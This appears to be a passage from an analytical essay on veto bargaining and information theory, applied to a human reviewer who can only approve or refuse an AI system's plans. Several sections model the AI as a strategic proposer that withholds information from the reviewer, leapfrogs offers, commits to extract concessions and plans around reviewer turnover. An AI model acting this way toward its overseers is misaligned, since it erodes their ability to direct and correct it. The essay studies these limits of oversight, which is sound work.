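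That supports the model, but an increase of 14 per cent is far smaller than the doubling from 50 to 100 in the forest example. The results above the threshold fit the model less well. Proposals there were slightly higher when the fallback was higher, whereas the simplest version of the model predicts lower proposals until the fallback reaches the middle voter's ideal. Romer and Rosenthal's version with uncertain turnout allows either result.

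The elections also show that superintendents didn't know their voters nearly as well as the model assumes. A setter with full information would ask for the most that half the voters would accept, and every budget would barely pass. But only 69 of the 111 districts passed a budget at the first attempt. Ladha and colleagues estimated that asking for $50 too much per student would cut the expected yes vote from 53.5 to 44.6 per cent, enough to lose.

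Voters were badly informed too. State grants averaged $229 per student, but people voted almost as though the grants didn't exist. This let the superintendents spend the grants on top of what voters thought they were approving. It also helped them by making the fallback look worse than it was, since the grants would still arrive after a refusal. If voters had known about the grants, nearly every district's fallback would have been above the threshold.

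From 1987 to 1990, an Oregon "safety net" law guaranteed every district at least its previous year's spending in dollars if voters rejected its budget. Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal found in *The twilight of the setter* that this sharply limited the setter's ability to threaten voters with the fallback. This is better evidence than a comparison between districts, because the rule changed within one state while superintendents kept their control of the ballot.

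Other studies suggest that some setters use their position more than others. Romer, Rosenthal and Munley studied 544 school districts in New York State in 1975–76 and found that large districts behaved more like budget maximisers, while proposals in small districts were closer to what the middle voter wanted. Stevens and Mason (1996), in *Political Markets, Property Tax Referenda, and Local School Spending*, examined Oregon referendums from 1981 to 1986 and found that spending was related to characteristics of the middle voter, but that the decisions of school boards and administrators were also important.

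### One offer, full information and no bluffing

In *The Setter Model*, a review of the theory and the evidence for it, Rosenthal (1990) acknowledges that the model puts "enormous, restrictive structure" on the political process. Several of its restrictions matter for a human reviewing an AI's plans.

The model allows only one offer. If the reviewer expects a better plan after a refusal, her fallback improves and she can hold out for more. But Duggan and Ma report earlier work by Primo showing that, with one reviewer and one issue, even an endless series of offers leads to the same outcome as a single offer.

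The system also has to know what she wants. Suppose the fallback is 30 and the system thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that her ideal is 50 and a 70 per cent chance that it is 40. She would accept 70 only in the first case, so proposing it gives an average outcome of 42, while she would accept 50 in both cases. A system that wants as much forest as possible on average therefore proposes 50, and a reviewer whose ideal is 50 gets it because the system is unsure what she wants. If the system were 80 per cent sure that her ideal was 50, it would propose 70. If her ideal was actually 40, she would refuse, leaving the fallback in place even though both sides would prefer a plan such as 45.

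*Delegation in Veto Bargaining* (2020) takes up this kind of uncertainty, but it lets the proposer offer a whole menu of options, which a bare veto rules out. An AI able to plan the long-term future would probably predict one person's answers much better than an Oregon superintendent could predict an election. The reviewer would then lose most of what she gains from the system's uncertainty, and the full-information model would describe her position more accurately than it described that of Oregon's voters.

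The reviewer's uncertainty is more dangerous, because her floor depends on her knowing the fallback. Banks (1990), in *Monopoly Agenda Control and Asymmetric Information*, studied a setter who alone knows what will happen after a rejection, so the proposal may give voters information about it. In the forest example, a proposal of 90 would suggest that the fallback is 10. If the fallback is really 30 and the reviewer believes it is 10, she accepts a plan 40 points from her ideal when she could have had one 20 points away. Voters who see this danger will be warier of high proposals. Banks (1993), in *Two-sided uncertainty in the monopoly agenda setter model*, found that when voters' preferences are also private, the setter proposes less than it would if voters knew the fallback.

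A reviewer may not know enough about the consequences to be sure what her ideal plan is. *Persuasion in Veto Bargaining* (2023) studies a proposer that can give her information before she decides. If she would already accept the proposer's favorite plan based on her average estimate of her ideal, the proposer does best by telling her nothing. Suppose the fallback is 0, the system's favorite plan is 100, and her ideal is equally likely to be 20 or 80. On average she is just willing to accept 100, but she would refuse it if she learned that her ideal was 20. The system therefore has no reason to help her find out. Bostrom's separate oracle would help here because it could inform her whether or not the system gained from it.

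A careful reviewer who cannot evaluate the plan can also refuse too much. Ali, Mihm and Siga (2026), in *The Cherry-Picking Trap*, give an example in which the proposer chooses from eight plans and the responder has a one in four chance of being able to evaluate the chosen plan. The proposer offers a plan that benefits both of them about 84 per cent of the time, yet only 34 per cent of its proposals pass, because a responder who cannot check the plan suspects that the proposer chose it at her expense. On average she gains 0.1 over the fallback, but she would gain 1.03 if the proposer drew one of the eight plans at random. Lupia (1992) is more hopeful about poorly informed voters, who can learn something from which groups are willing to pay to influence an election.

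Finally, the reviewer might bluff. If her ideal is 50 and the fallback is 30, she would like the system to think her ideal is 40, because it would then propose 50. She could also threaten to reject anything above 55. The system might believe she would reject 70, since she is indifferent between that plan and the fallback. Rejecting 60 would leave her 10 points worse off than accepting it, so the threat is much less believable there.

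*Bureaucratic Agenda Control* (Eavey and Miller, 1983) reports laboratory experiments in which people with a monopoly on the agenda could bargain with a voting body but could not impose their favourite outcome on it. That is encouraging for the reviewer, although the monopolists were also human. A system that could predict her answer would know whether her threat to refuse was a bluff. An actual refusal would be stronger evidence to a less certain system than anything she said, but with only one offer, refusing would also leave her with the fallback.

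## Repeated refusal as a way to steer

If the system has to propose another plan after each refusal, the reviewer can refuse everything except the plan she wants. The system will eventually propose that plan, because otherwise it gets nothing done. If this works, a bare veto lets her direct the system.

In the forest example, the reviewer wants 50 per cent of the fields to become forest, the system wants 100, and the fallback is 30. Suppose she will refuse anything but 50, however many proposals the system makes. The only possible outcomes are then 50 and 30, and the system prefers 50, so it proposes 50. In effect, she is now making the take-it-or-leave-it offer.

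Even then, she can only get plans that the system prefers to the fallback. If her ideal were 20, no number of refusals would make the system propose it, because the system would rather stay at 30. Chidi can get clean water by refusing other plans only if the system would rather supply it than do nothing.

Within that limit, the strategy works only if the reviewer knows what she wants, can wait for it, can convince the system that she will keep refusing, and has as many refusals as she needs.

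Bela has no complete plan for the world, but she can steer by refusing any plan that takes farmland. The system then leaves the farmland alone and decides everything else itself, so she steers only on the issues where she has a rule. Many people would find out what they want from the long-term future only by reading plans for it, so they could not settle on a rule beforehand. After each refusal, the system would have to guess what they objected to.

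### Influence without refusals

If the strategy works well, the reviewer may never have to refuse anything. This follows from Friedrich's rule of anticipated reactions. Cameron and McCarty (2004), in *Models of Vetoes and Veto Bargaining*, apply the idea to the US Congress, which writes bills that the president can veto. If Congress knows exactly what the president will accept, it never sends him a bill he would veto, but its bills may be very different from those it would have written if he had no veto.

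Counting vetoes therefore can't measure the power of a veto. If the fallback is 30, the reviewer's veto power brings the forest plan down from 100 to 70, and she approves it. If the fallback is 0, her veto power changes nothing, and she approves the plan at 100. An outsider who saw only her approvals couldn't tell the two cases apart.

### Commitment

The hard part is convincing the system that she will refuse a plan such as 60, which she likes better than the fallback.

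In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling argued that a bargainer can gain by giving up the freedom to back down, as long as the other side can see that he has done so. For example, a house buyer could make an enforceable bet with a third party that he will not pay more than a certain price. He would lose the bet if he paid more, so a seller who knows about it has to accept his price or lose the sale.

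A reviewer could publish her rule in advance and stake her job on keeping to it. Schelling also noted that a bargainer can gain by sending an agent whose incentives differ from his own. A public that wants 50 per cent forest could appoint a reviewer who wants 40. If the fallback is 30, she accepts nothing above 50, so the system proposes 50 and she never has to bluff. But she would also block some good plans. If the fallback were 45 and the system wanted exactly 50, she would refuse the plan that the public likes best.

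The system can commit itself too. If its code lets it propose only 70, and the reviewer can verify this, her threat to hold out for 50 is useless.

A threat conveys little if nothing commits the person making it to carrying it out. Cameron and McCarty explain a model by Steven Matthews (1989) in which the president makes a speech before Congress writes a bill. In the most informative case, a president who would happily sign Congress's favourite bill says so, and every other kind of president makes the same threat. Presidents who threaten cannot reveal exactly how strict they are, because a moderate president would copy a stricter one's speech to get a better bill. Some of them would sign Congress's favourite bill if Congress passed it anyway.

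### Would people refuse at a cost to themselves?

People do refuse offers that would leave them better off. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and the other accepts or rejects the proposal. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything. A player who cared only about money would accept any positive amount.

Güth, Schmittberger and Schwarze ran the first well-known ultimatum game experiment in 1982. Inexperienced players most often proposed an even split, but on average they offered roughly a third of the money. Some recipients turned down positive offers. Oosterbeek, Sloof and van de Kuilen (2004) combined 75 results from 37 papers and found that the average offer was 40 per cent of the money and that recipients rejected 16 per cent of offers.

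The forest example becomes an ultimatum game if a point of distance matters equally to the reviewer and the system. Compared with the fallback of 30, any plan between 50 and 70 gives them 40 points of benefit in total. At 70 the system gets all 40, and at 50 each gets 20. A plan at 54 would give the reviewer 40 per cent of the benefit. If she refused low offers as ordinary players do, and the system knew it, she would get a plan very close to her ideal.

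The experiments probably overstate how firm a reviewer would be, though. Oosterbeek and colleagues found fewer rejections when the sum was larger, and it is easier to give up a few dollars for fairness than an end to malaria. Sanfey and colleagues (2003) found that people rejected unfair offers from a computer less often than the same offers from a human. People seem to refuse partly out of anger at another person, which a machine may not provoke as much. The players also usually know how much money is being divided, whereas a reviewer may not know how much the system gains from its plan.

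### Why refusing again may achieve nothing

In what political scientists call sequential veto bargaining, the proposer can make another offer after each refusal. Primo showed that a proposer who knows the reviewer's preferences makes the same offer however many rounds there are, so repeated refusal wins the reviewer no concessions.

Cameron and McCarty reason backward from the last round, where the system offers 70 and the reviewer accepts. Suppose the system also offers 70 in the round before. If she refuses, she gets 30 for now and 70 later, and both are 20 points from her ideal. She gains nothing by waiting, so the system has no reason to offer less than 70. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round, even if one side is more patient than the other.

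Primo extended the result to bargaining with no last round. Endlessly repeated games usually have many possible outcomes because each player can reward or punish the other later. Neither can do that here, because the reviewer can block any plan and the system can block any change by not proposing it.

There may be an exception if the reviewer is infinitely patient, meaning that she cares about the distant future as much as the present. Cameron and McCarty dismiss this case as a technical curiosity, which seems fair for a president with a four-year term, but someone deciding humanity's long-term future might be that patient.

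### What the system doesn't know

A reviewer can win concessions by refusing if the system is unsure what she wants. In Cameron and McCarty's example, the fallback is 0, the system wants 100, and the reviewer's ideal is either 25 or 60. She would accept 100 if her ideal is 60, but nothing above 50 if it is 25.

Suppose the system asks for 100 first and plans to offer 50 after a refusal, on the assumption that a reviewer who refuses must want 25. A reviewer who wants 60 might then refuse 100 even though she prefers it to the fallback of 0. Accepting would leave her 40 points from her ideal, while refusing can get her 50, which is 10 points away. But the process might end after her refusal and leave her with 0, which is 60 points away. If the chance of that is less than 60 per cent, she does better to refuse. A system that expects this learns less from a refusal and may do better to offer 50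 straight away.

A reviewer who judges many plans can also build a reputation by refusing some of the early ones. In a model by Nolan McCarty (1997), a moderate president may veto a bill he likes to look stricter when Congress writes the next one. Congress may respond by offering him better bills early in his term. A Last Judge would have no later use for such a reputation because it decides only once.

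Ali, Kartik and Kleiner (2023), in *Sequential Veto Bargaining with Incomplete Information*, analyse bargaining that can go on forever, in which the proposer doesn't know the reviewer's ideal outcome and can't commit to future offers. They start from a conjecture by the economist Ronald Coase. As Evdokimov (2022) explains in *The Coase Conjecture and Agreement Rules in Policy Bargaining*, customers of a monopolist selling a durable good expect it to cut the price later, so they wait, and the monopolist can't charge much even now.

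A system that always improves its offer after a refusal has the same problem. Ali and colleagues show that it may start with demanding plans but then concede so quickly that a patient reviewer gets almost exactly what she wants, unless her ideal is extreme. Her private information largely cancels the system's advantage as the only proposer. This is the best theoretical support for steering by refusal, because she doesn't need to commit to anything and only needs the system to be unsure of her ideal and to keep trying for agreement.

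But the system can sometimes avoid the problem by making an offer on the other side of her ideal, a tactic Ali and colleagues call leapfrogging. Suppose the fallback is 0, the system wants 100, and it thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that her ideal is 40 and an 80 per cent chance that it is 60. If it kept making concessions until she would accept with either ideal, it would end up at 80. Instead, it first offers about 20.

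If her ideal is 40, she accepts the plan of 20, because the system would take a refusal to mean that her ideal is 60 and would then offer only 100. If her ideal is 60, plans of 20 and 100 are equally far from it, so she refuses 20 and then accepts 100. The system gets an average of about 84 instead of 80. The reviewer who wants 60 ends up 40 points from her ideal instead of 20, because the system learned from her refusal that she will accept more forest. A seller couldn't do this to a buyer, since every buyer prefers a lower price.

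Ali and colleagues prove that when a reviewer's ideal could lie anywhere in a range, a patient system can, under certain conditions, do almost as well by leapfrogging as by committing in advance to a whole series of offers. The outcome is as if the system let her choose any plan at or above some minimum. If the minimum were 40, a reviewer who wanted 70 would get 70, one who wanted 30 would get 40, and one who wanted 10 would keep the fallback. So her private information can still help her a lot, especially if her ideal isn't too far from the system's.

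The same situation can lead to either rapid concessions or leapfrogging. Which one occurs depends on what each side expects of the other, and Ali and colleagues suggest that norms settle this. A reviewer therefore cannot count on the favourable outcome just because she is patient.

### A system that can predict her

The reviewer's advantage in all these models comes from something the system doesn't know. If the system can predict her accurately, she loses that advantage and Primo's result applies again. In the original example, with a fallback of 30, the system knows her ideal is 50 and offers 70. If she refuses, it learns nothing new about her preferences, so it offers 70 again.

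But prediction can also help her. If she would refuse everything above 50, a system that predicts her accurately will offer 50 without making her prove it. Her power then depends on what she would do when refusing means giving something up. A patient reviewer who always chooses whatever is best for her at the time gets 70, while a more stubborn one gets 50.

### Vetoes by American presidents

The largest body of evidence on repeated refusal comes from vetoes by US presidents. Charles Cameron's book *Veto Bargaining* (2000) covers the 434 vetoes issued from 1945 to 1992. His later survey, *The Presidential Veto*, reports that presidents vetoed only about 2 per cent of all bills passed by Congress. But when the other party controlled Congress, they vetoed as many as 20 per cent of the very important bills.

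Congress sometimes changes a vetoed bill and passes it again. Wikisum's *Cameron*, an anonymous student summary of the book, states that Congress made some concession in 80 per cent of re-passed bills. Wikisum warns readers not to rely on the summary, so the figure is only a rough guide.

Even if the figure is right, it does not mean that presidents got their way after 80 per cent of vetoes. It leaves out bills that Congress never passed again, and Cameron notes that a veto usually kills a less important bill. It also counts a small concession the same as a large one. The evidence supports the more modest claim that refusal can improve a plan when the proposer wants it badly enough to try again.

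Presidents can also explain what they want. When Barack Obama vetoed the bill H.R. 1777, he promised to sign it if Congress sent it back "having appropriately addressed these concerns". A reviewer with a bare veto could say something similar, but the system would not have to act on it. In one respect, presidents have less power than a reviewer whose refusal is final, because Congress can override a veto with two-thirds majorities. Congress tried to override about half of the vetoes it had the chance to, and about 45 per cent of those attempts succeeded.

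*Veto Threat Bargaining with a Bicameral Congress* describes a steep fall in vetoes over three decades in which presidents routinely threatened them. George W. Bush and Obama each vetoed only 12 bills, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Veto Threats and Vetoes in the George W. Bush and Obama Administrations*. Bills that passed despite an explicit threat were vetoed more often than those that had drawn a weaker warning, so Congress had some reason to take the threats seriously. Friedrich's rule would predict the fall in vetoes if Congress were changing bills in response to the threats. But there are no presidents without a veto to compare these presidents with, which Cameron considers a serious obstacle to measuring how much the veto changes legislation.

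### Running out of refusals

Waiting is harder for the reviewer if the fallback gets worse with time. While Bela holds out for a plan that leaves the farmland alone, people keep dying of malaria, and her refusal does more harm each year.

The number of refusals may also be limited. In Bostrom's proposal, the builders abandon the project after a few refusals. Once the reviewer has only one refusal left, she is back in the one-offer model. She can no longer win a better offer by pretending to be strict, because no other offer will follow. For the same reason, Cameron and McCarty predict fewer vetoes of important bills at the end of a legislative session.

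School district officials in New York State propose a budget to voters, and if voters reject it, officials can hold a second vote on a revised one. After a second rejection, the district cannot raise spending above the previous year's level. Evdokimov reports about 750 of these elections a year. From 2015 to 2019, voters rejected between 0.7 and 2.4 per cent of first proposals each year, and between 16.7 and 33.3 per cent of the revised ones. Districts that reach a second vote are an unusual group, so the higher rate doesn't show that voters become stricter after refusing once.

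Evdokimov's model shows how a second chance can benefit the proposer instead of the voters. In the forest example, suppose the fallback is 0 and the reviewer's ideal is either 20 or 60. The system first offers 80. If she refuses, it concludes that her ideal is 20 and offers 40. A patient reviewer whose ideal is 60 gains nothing by refusing, because 40 is as far below her ideal as 80 is above it. So she accepts 80, although both sides know that the system would lower its offer if she refused.

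### When each accepted plan becomes the next fallback

In the bargaining described so far, accepting a plan ends the process, but a system might submit new plans for as long as it operates. Each accepted plan then becomes the fallback if the next one is rejected. Buisseret and Bernhardt (2017) study this kind of bargaining in *Dynamics of Policymaking*, using two periods in which new people may take over the power to propose or to veto.

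With the same reviewer throughout, her veto still protects her. Once she has accepted 70, the system cannot get her to accept more. The danger comes when somebody with different aims takes her place, even for one decision. Suppose the system always asks for the most it can get:

| Decision | Reviewer's ideal | Fallback | Plans she accepts | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 30 | 30 to 70 | 70 |
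| 2 | 50 | 70 | 30 to 70 | 70 |
| 3 | 80 | 70 | 70 to 90 | 90 |
| 4 | 50 | 90 | 10 to 90 | 90 |

The last reviewer would accept anything down to 10, but the system has no reason to propose less than 90. If she refuses every new plan, the forest will stay at 90. Repeated refusal works only if the system dislikes the fallback, and by now it prefers the fallback to anything she would ask for. In Buisseret and Bernhardt's model, a new proposer with opposite aims might reverse the change, but here the system is always the proposer.

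A system that plans ahead may ask for less at first. Suppose it knows that a reviewer who wants 80 will replace the one who wants 50, and that the new reviewer will accept anything no further from 80 than the current level. If the system gets 70 now, it can get only 90 later. If it gets 60 now, it can get 100 later. A system that cares more about the later outcome therefore proposes 60. Buisseret and Bernhardt find the same kind of restraint in politics. In 1969, left-wing members of Britain's Labour Party who wanted to abolish the House of Lords helped defeat their own government's plan to reform it. Their leader, Michael Foot, feared that a reformed chamber would have more legitimacy and last longer.

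Buisseret and Bernhardt show that a reviewer who also plans ahead may end up worse off. Assume that she and the system both give the two decisions equal weight. If she thinks only about the present, she accepts no more than 70, and the system's best plans leave her a total of 60 points from her ideal over the two periods, for example 20 and then 40. If she looks ahead, she sees that refusing would keep the forest at 30 for now but let the system get 100 from her successor. That would put her 20 points from her ideal and then 50, a total of 70. She would therefore accept up to 85 now, since her successor would keep it there and the total would again be 70. A system that can predict this proposes 85. She would do better if she could commit to refusing anything above 70, but the threat is no longer believable once she has seen what her successor would accept.

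## How much information a yes or no carries

A reviewer with a bare veto can only answer yes or no, however the bargaining goes. If she could write to the system, she might explain that she likes the malaria campaign, objects to the farmland clause and prefers bed nets to drugs. Instead, she has to combine these views into a single yes or no. Information theory, the mathematics of messages, can measure how much information her answer carries.

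### Bits and entropy

A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers were equally likely beforehand. Two such answers can distinguish four possibilities, three can distinguish eight, and *n* can distinguish 2ⁿ. Picking out one of *N* equally likely possibilities therefore takes log₂ *N* bits, where log₂ *N* is the number of times you double 1 to reach *N*.

If some messages are likelier than others, a message with probability *p* carries log₂(1/*p*) bits, so an unlikely message tells its receiver more. Stony Brook University's *The Mathematics of Communication* gives the letter E as 12.7 per cent of English text and Z as 0.1 per cent. On those frequencies an E carries about 3 bits and a Z about 10. The average over all possible messages, weighted by how often each occurs, is the entropy, which Claude Shannon introduced into the study of communication in 1948:

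*H* = *p*₁ log₂(1/*p*₁) + *p*₂ log₂(1/*p*₂) + … + *p*ₘ log₂(1/*p*ₘ)

A reviewer has only two possible messages, so her entropy depends on how often she accepts:

| Share of plans she accepts | Bits in a yes | Bits in a no | Average per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 90% | 0.15 | 3.32 | 0.47 |
| 99% | 0.01 | 6.64 | 0.08 |

A reviewer's yes or no carries at most one bit on average, and it carries a full bit only if she accepts exactly half the plans. A rare refusal carries more than one bit because it is unexpected, but it happens too seldom to raise the average above one. Over 100 plans, a reviewer who accepts 99 per cent conveys about 8 bits, while one who accepts half conveys 100.

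These figures assume that the system knows only her acceptance rate. If it can predict each answer, it learns nothing from the answers. In the forest example with a fallback of 30, a system that knows her ideal learns zero bits when she accepts 70, even though her veto has brought the plan down from 100. The system must have learned about her ideal in some other way, perhaps by studying her. The entropy of her answers measures only how much they add to what the system already knew, so it doesn't capture everything the veto achieves.

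### Yudkowsky's 1.6 bits

Yudkowsky himself made a similar count. He thought that if the first attempt at extrapolating humanity's wishes failed, the programmers might try a different starting point, such as an idealised generic human with an initial push towards altruism. He would allow them at least three tries, "equating to 1.6 bits of influence over the future".

Yudkowsky's figure of 1.585 bits is log₂ 3, the information needed to pick one of three equally likely candidates. It is right if the programmers are certain to launch one of the three. But they can also reject all three, so their answers can run in four ways: yes; no, yes; no, no, yes; or no, no, no. Four outcomes give log₂ 4, or 2 bits.

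Three tries can carry at most 2 bits, because the process ends at the first yes and so has only four possible outcomes: a yes on the first, second or third try, or three noes. Three separate yes-or-no answers could carry 3 bits if all three were always given. In general, *n* tries carry at most log₂(*n* + 1) bits, and they reach that maximum only if all the outcomes are equally likely. If the programmers accepted each candidate with a probability of 90 per cent, three tries would carry only about 0.52 bits.

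Yudkowsky said programmers should be extremely reluctant to look through sixteen solutions for a good one. Picking one of sixteen takes 4 bits of information, so by his standards even 4 bits is a lot of influence for a few people to have over everyone's future.

Yudkowsky's count of 1.6 bits leaves out the influence that programmers have when they write the candidates. He acknowledges elsewhere in the essay that an AI's initial conditions have a large effect on humanity whatever the programmers intend. The figure therefore describes the selection fairly well but understates the power of people who both write and judge the candidates. It comes closer to measuring the total influence of an outside judge who didn't help write them.

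### A sentence compared with a yes

A short written instruction carries far more information than a yes or no. In *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), Shannon estimated the entropy of English by having someone guess passages from a biography of Thomas Jefferson letter by letter. When the reader could see the previous 100 letters, the first guess at the next one was right 80 times out of 100. Because English is so predictable, Shannon put the information in each letter at only around one bit, with bounds of 0.6 and 1.3 bits. He counted the space between words as a letter.

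Suppose Bela could tell the system "End malaria but take no farmland". That message has 32 characters including spaces, so it carries about 32 bits by Shannon's estimate, or between 19 and 42 by his bounds. The figure could be higher, since a short message gives the reader less context than 100 letters of a biography. It would be lower if the system already expected her to object to taking farmland. To convey 32 bits with yes-or-no answers, she would have to judge at least 32 plans, or about 400 if she accepted 99 per cent of them.

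Even one word carries more information than a yes or no, which carries at most one bit. Shannon calculated an average of 11.82 bits per word from the frequencies of English words, ignoring context. Chidi, who wanted clean water, could tell the system more with the word "water" than with eleven yes-or-no answers about malaria plans. He would also be choosing the subject, which he can't do with any number of those answers.

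### What information has to do with control

The cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby connected information with control in his law of requisite variety (1956), where variety means the number of distinct states something can take. Suppose a machine faces ten kinds of disturbance, each needing a different response to keep the machine running normally, but its regulator has only two responses. If the same response always gives different results for different disturbances, at least five different results remain possible however well the regulator chooses. According to Principia Cybernetica Web's *Law of Requisite Variety*, the available information limits how much "appropriate selection" anyone can perform.

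A reviewer can reduce any number of possible outcomes to one by refusing every plan, because every refusal leads to the same fallback. The law might seem to show that she can control almost nothing, since she has only two responses to an enormous variety of plans. But the veto breaks one of the law's conditions, which is that the same response to two different plans must lead to different results.

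Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control* (2000), provide a theorem that allows for this. They compare a controller that observes a system before acting on it with one that acts blindly, and measure control by how much of the uncertainty about the system's final state each removes. Their result is:

Δ*H*(with observation) ≤ Δ*H*(blind) + *I*

Each Δ*H* is a reduction in entropy, and the blind one is the largest reduction possible with blind control. *I* is the mutual information between the system's initial state and the controller's action, which is how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. Each bit the controller gathers therefore removes at most one bit of uncertainty beyond what blind control could remove.

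A simple example is a switch that is equally likely to be at 0 or 1, which a controller can leave alone or flip. Flipping it without looking leaves it equally likely to be in either position. If the controller looks first and flips the switch only when it is at 1, the switch always ends at 0, so one bit of information has removed one bit of uncertainty. If the controller misreads the switch one time in ten, 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain.

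Suppose the system is equally likely to present any of 1,024 plans, which is 10 bits of uncertainty. The reviewer may spend months on the biographies and statistics that Bostrom's oracle offers and take in millions of bits, but only her yes or no affects the outcome, so *I* is at most one bit. She can still remove all ten bits of uncertainty by refusing every plan unread, since everyone then knows that the fallback will happen. Refusing everything is a form of blind control. Touchette and Lloyd's longer paper, *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, gives the example of a hand brake, which works in the same way whatever the vehicle is doing.

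A reviewer who wants one of the plans gains little from being certain of the fallback, and Touchette and Lloyd point out that control requires more than limiting entropy. Their theorem is more informative about steering toward the plan she wants if we treat the system as the controller and her favourite plan as the target it has to match. Suppose her favourite is equally likely to be any of the 1,024 plans, and the system knows nothing else about her. If it picks a plan blindly, there are 10 bits of uncertainty about how far that plan is from her favourite. Each bit the system learns from her removes at most one bit of uncertainty, so at least 9 remain after one answer.

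A Last Judge gives that bit only after the system has written the plan, so the judge's wishes can shape the plan only if the system learned about them beforehand. Coherent extrapolated volition is supposed to work this way, since Yudkowsky imagined the machine drawing on detailed knowledge of people's minds. If it succeeds, that knowledge provides most of the direction and the judge provides almost none.

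A reviewer who approves plans one at a time keeps supplying information, but the world also keeps producing new uncertainty. Touchette and Lloyd consider a chaotic system in which every available action makes small differences grow. To hold it near a chosen state, the controller has to gather at least as many bits at each step as the system's own motion adds. *Passive Entropy Rate Bounds the Information Required for Feedback Control* (2026) develops a related limit for control that runs continuously. If each new plan added five bits of uncertainty about things the reviewer cared about, one bit per plan would still let her stop the plans, but it would not let her keep the world on a course she chose.

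Bela's later answers may also give the system less information than her first. *Thermodynamics of feedback controlled systems* (2008) shows that a series of measurements reduces entropy by no more than the same number of independent ones would, because only new information contributes to the reduction. If Bela refuses ten plans in a row for taking farmland, the tenth refusal adds little to the first nine.

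One objection to arguments of this kind comes from biology. Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety* describes a bacterium that has only two actions, increasing or decreasing its random movement, yet still manages to find food and avoid poisons in a complicated environment. It moves more when conditions are bad and less when they are good. A reviewer could search in the same way by refusing plans until a good one turned up. This works if good plans are common among those she sees. If one plan in ten suited her, she would expect to see about ten before finding one, but if only one in a billion did, she would in practice never find it. The system also picks every plan she sees, whereas the bacterium's surroundings don't pick which spot it will try next.

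### Twenty questions

In the parlour game twenty questions, one player thinks of something and the other tries to identify it by asking yes-or-no questions. Twenty answers can distinguish 2²⁰ possibilities, just over a million. Thirty-three can distinguish about 8.6 billion, enough to identify anyone alive. A few dozen acceptances and refusals might therefore be enough for a reviewer with a veto to tell the system exactly which future she wants.

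The game works because the player who needs the information chooses questions that split the remaining possibilities in half. For example, asking "Is this person older than the median age?" leaves about half of humanity whatever the answer. Similarly, in Touchette and Lloyd's theory, the best measurement divides a range into equal parts when every position in it is equally likely.

Asking someone to accept or reject one complete plan yields much less information. It is like asking "Is it Maria Lopez, of 14 Harbour Street?", where a no rules out only her. Such a question yields about four billionths of a bit on average, and a player who asked nothing else would typically need more than four billion guesses.

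Rejecting one plan can rule out similar ones too, which makes real plans more informative than names. With a fallback of 30 in the forest example, the reviewer accepts 70 only if her ideal is 50 or more, so her answer divides the range of possible ideals. There are 101 whole percentages from 0 to 100, and seven good questions could find the right one. But if she says yes to 70, the system covers 70 per cent of the fields with forest instead of asking another question, as the player would after hearing "yes, older than the median" in the game. The system may never find out whether her ideal was 50 or 65.

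The system also has little reason to ask good questions, unless its designers have given it a goal that requires knowing what she wants. It learns most from plans she is as likely to refuse as to accept, and a system that wants its plans approved will avoid those. The better it becomes at writing plans she will accept, the less her answers tell it. (What she might gain by refusing strategically is a matter of bargaining and does not raise the number of bits an answer can hold.)

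### The amount of information and its value

The number of bits in an answer does not measure its importance, so someone could object to counting them when a single bit might decide whether humanity survives. Shannon's measure depends only on the probabilities of the messages, not on what they are about. Suppose one plan in a hundred would kill everyone, and the reviewer always spots it. Her answers carry 0.08 bits on average. They would carry the same amount if the plan she always spotted would only paint the world's road signs an ugly colour.

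The value of information is separate from its amount. It is how much better things turn out when someone can act on the information than when they can't. Control theorists have made some progress towards including it. According to *Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems* (2021), Delvenne and Sandberg extended Touchette and Lloyd's analysis from entropy to a broader class of cost functions, which score outcomes by how bad they are.

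A veto can be valuable even though it carries few bits of information. The low bit count limits how precisely the reviewer can specify the future she wants. If she saves humanity by rejecting a plan, she still hasn't told the system whether she would have preferred a future with more forest.

Blocking also takes much less information than directing. If the worst 1 per cent of futures are disasters, ruling them out takes about 0.01 bits. Narrowing the possibilities to the best 1 per cent takes 6.6 bits, and to the best one in a million about 20. Yudkowsky similarly proposed that extrapolated volition should require less agreement among people to rule out a narrow slice of possible futures than to steer humanity into one.

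The asymmetry reverses if nearly all the plans a system might write are disasters. When only one plan in a thousand is acceptable, picking it out takes about 10 bits, and a single yes or no supplies at most one. The reviewer can still reject the other 999 without being able to say what is wrong with any of them, and each time she gets the fallback.

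## When a veto prevents disaster and when it does not

The best argument for a veto is that a reviewer can refuse without giving a reason. If a plan would kill everyone, she only has to see that it is worse than the fallback and answer no. She doesn't have to know what a good future looks like or win any concession from the system. If people can tolerate the fallback, one correct refusal can save them. The protection depends on how reliably she recognises a bad plan and on whether the system stops when she refuses.

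### What a perfect veto is worth

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) is a small model of a single veto. A robot is considering an action whose value to a human is *U*, but it isn't sure what *U* is. It can act immediately, switch itself off, which is worth 0, or tell the human what it intends and wait for her to allow the action or switch it off. The action corresponds to the system's plan, and the switched-off robot to the fallback.

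Suppose for now that the robot always waits. If nobody reviewed the plan, the sensible policy would be to run it when its average value, E[*U*], is above 0 and otherwise to cancel it. A perfect reviewer does better because she lets the plan through only when it is actually good. Her veto adds:

E[max(*U*, 0)] − max(E[*U*], 0)

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that the expected gain from a veto is never negative. It equals the expected benefit of the good outcomes or the expected harm of the bad ones, whichever is smaller.

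A plan with a 60 per cent chance of being worth +10 and a 40 per cent chance of being worth −20 has an average value of −2, so nobody should run it unreviewed. With a perfect reviewer, its average value rises to 6, because she accepts the good version and rejects the bad one.

In this example the veto let people have the benefits of a plan that was otherwise too risky. It didn't avert a disaster, since sensible people would have cancelled the plan anyway. If the chance of the good outcome were 80 per cent, the plan would be worth 4 on average and people would run it without a review. A perfect reviewer would raise that value to 8, entirely by preventing harm. So a veto averts disasters only where people would otherwise have gone ahead, perhaps because they were confident or a rival was close behind.

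### A reviewer who makes mistakes

If the reviewer gives the wrong answer 10 per cent of the time, whether the plan is good or bad, the plan in the first example is worth 4.6, which is still much better than cancelling it. She lets through nine tenths of the benefit, which is 5.4, and a tenth of the expected harm, which is 0.8.

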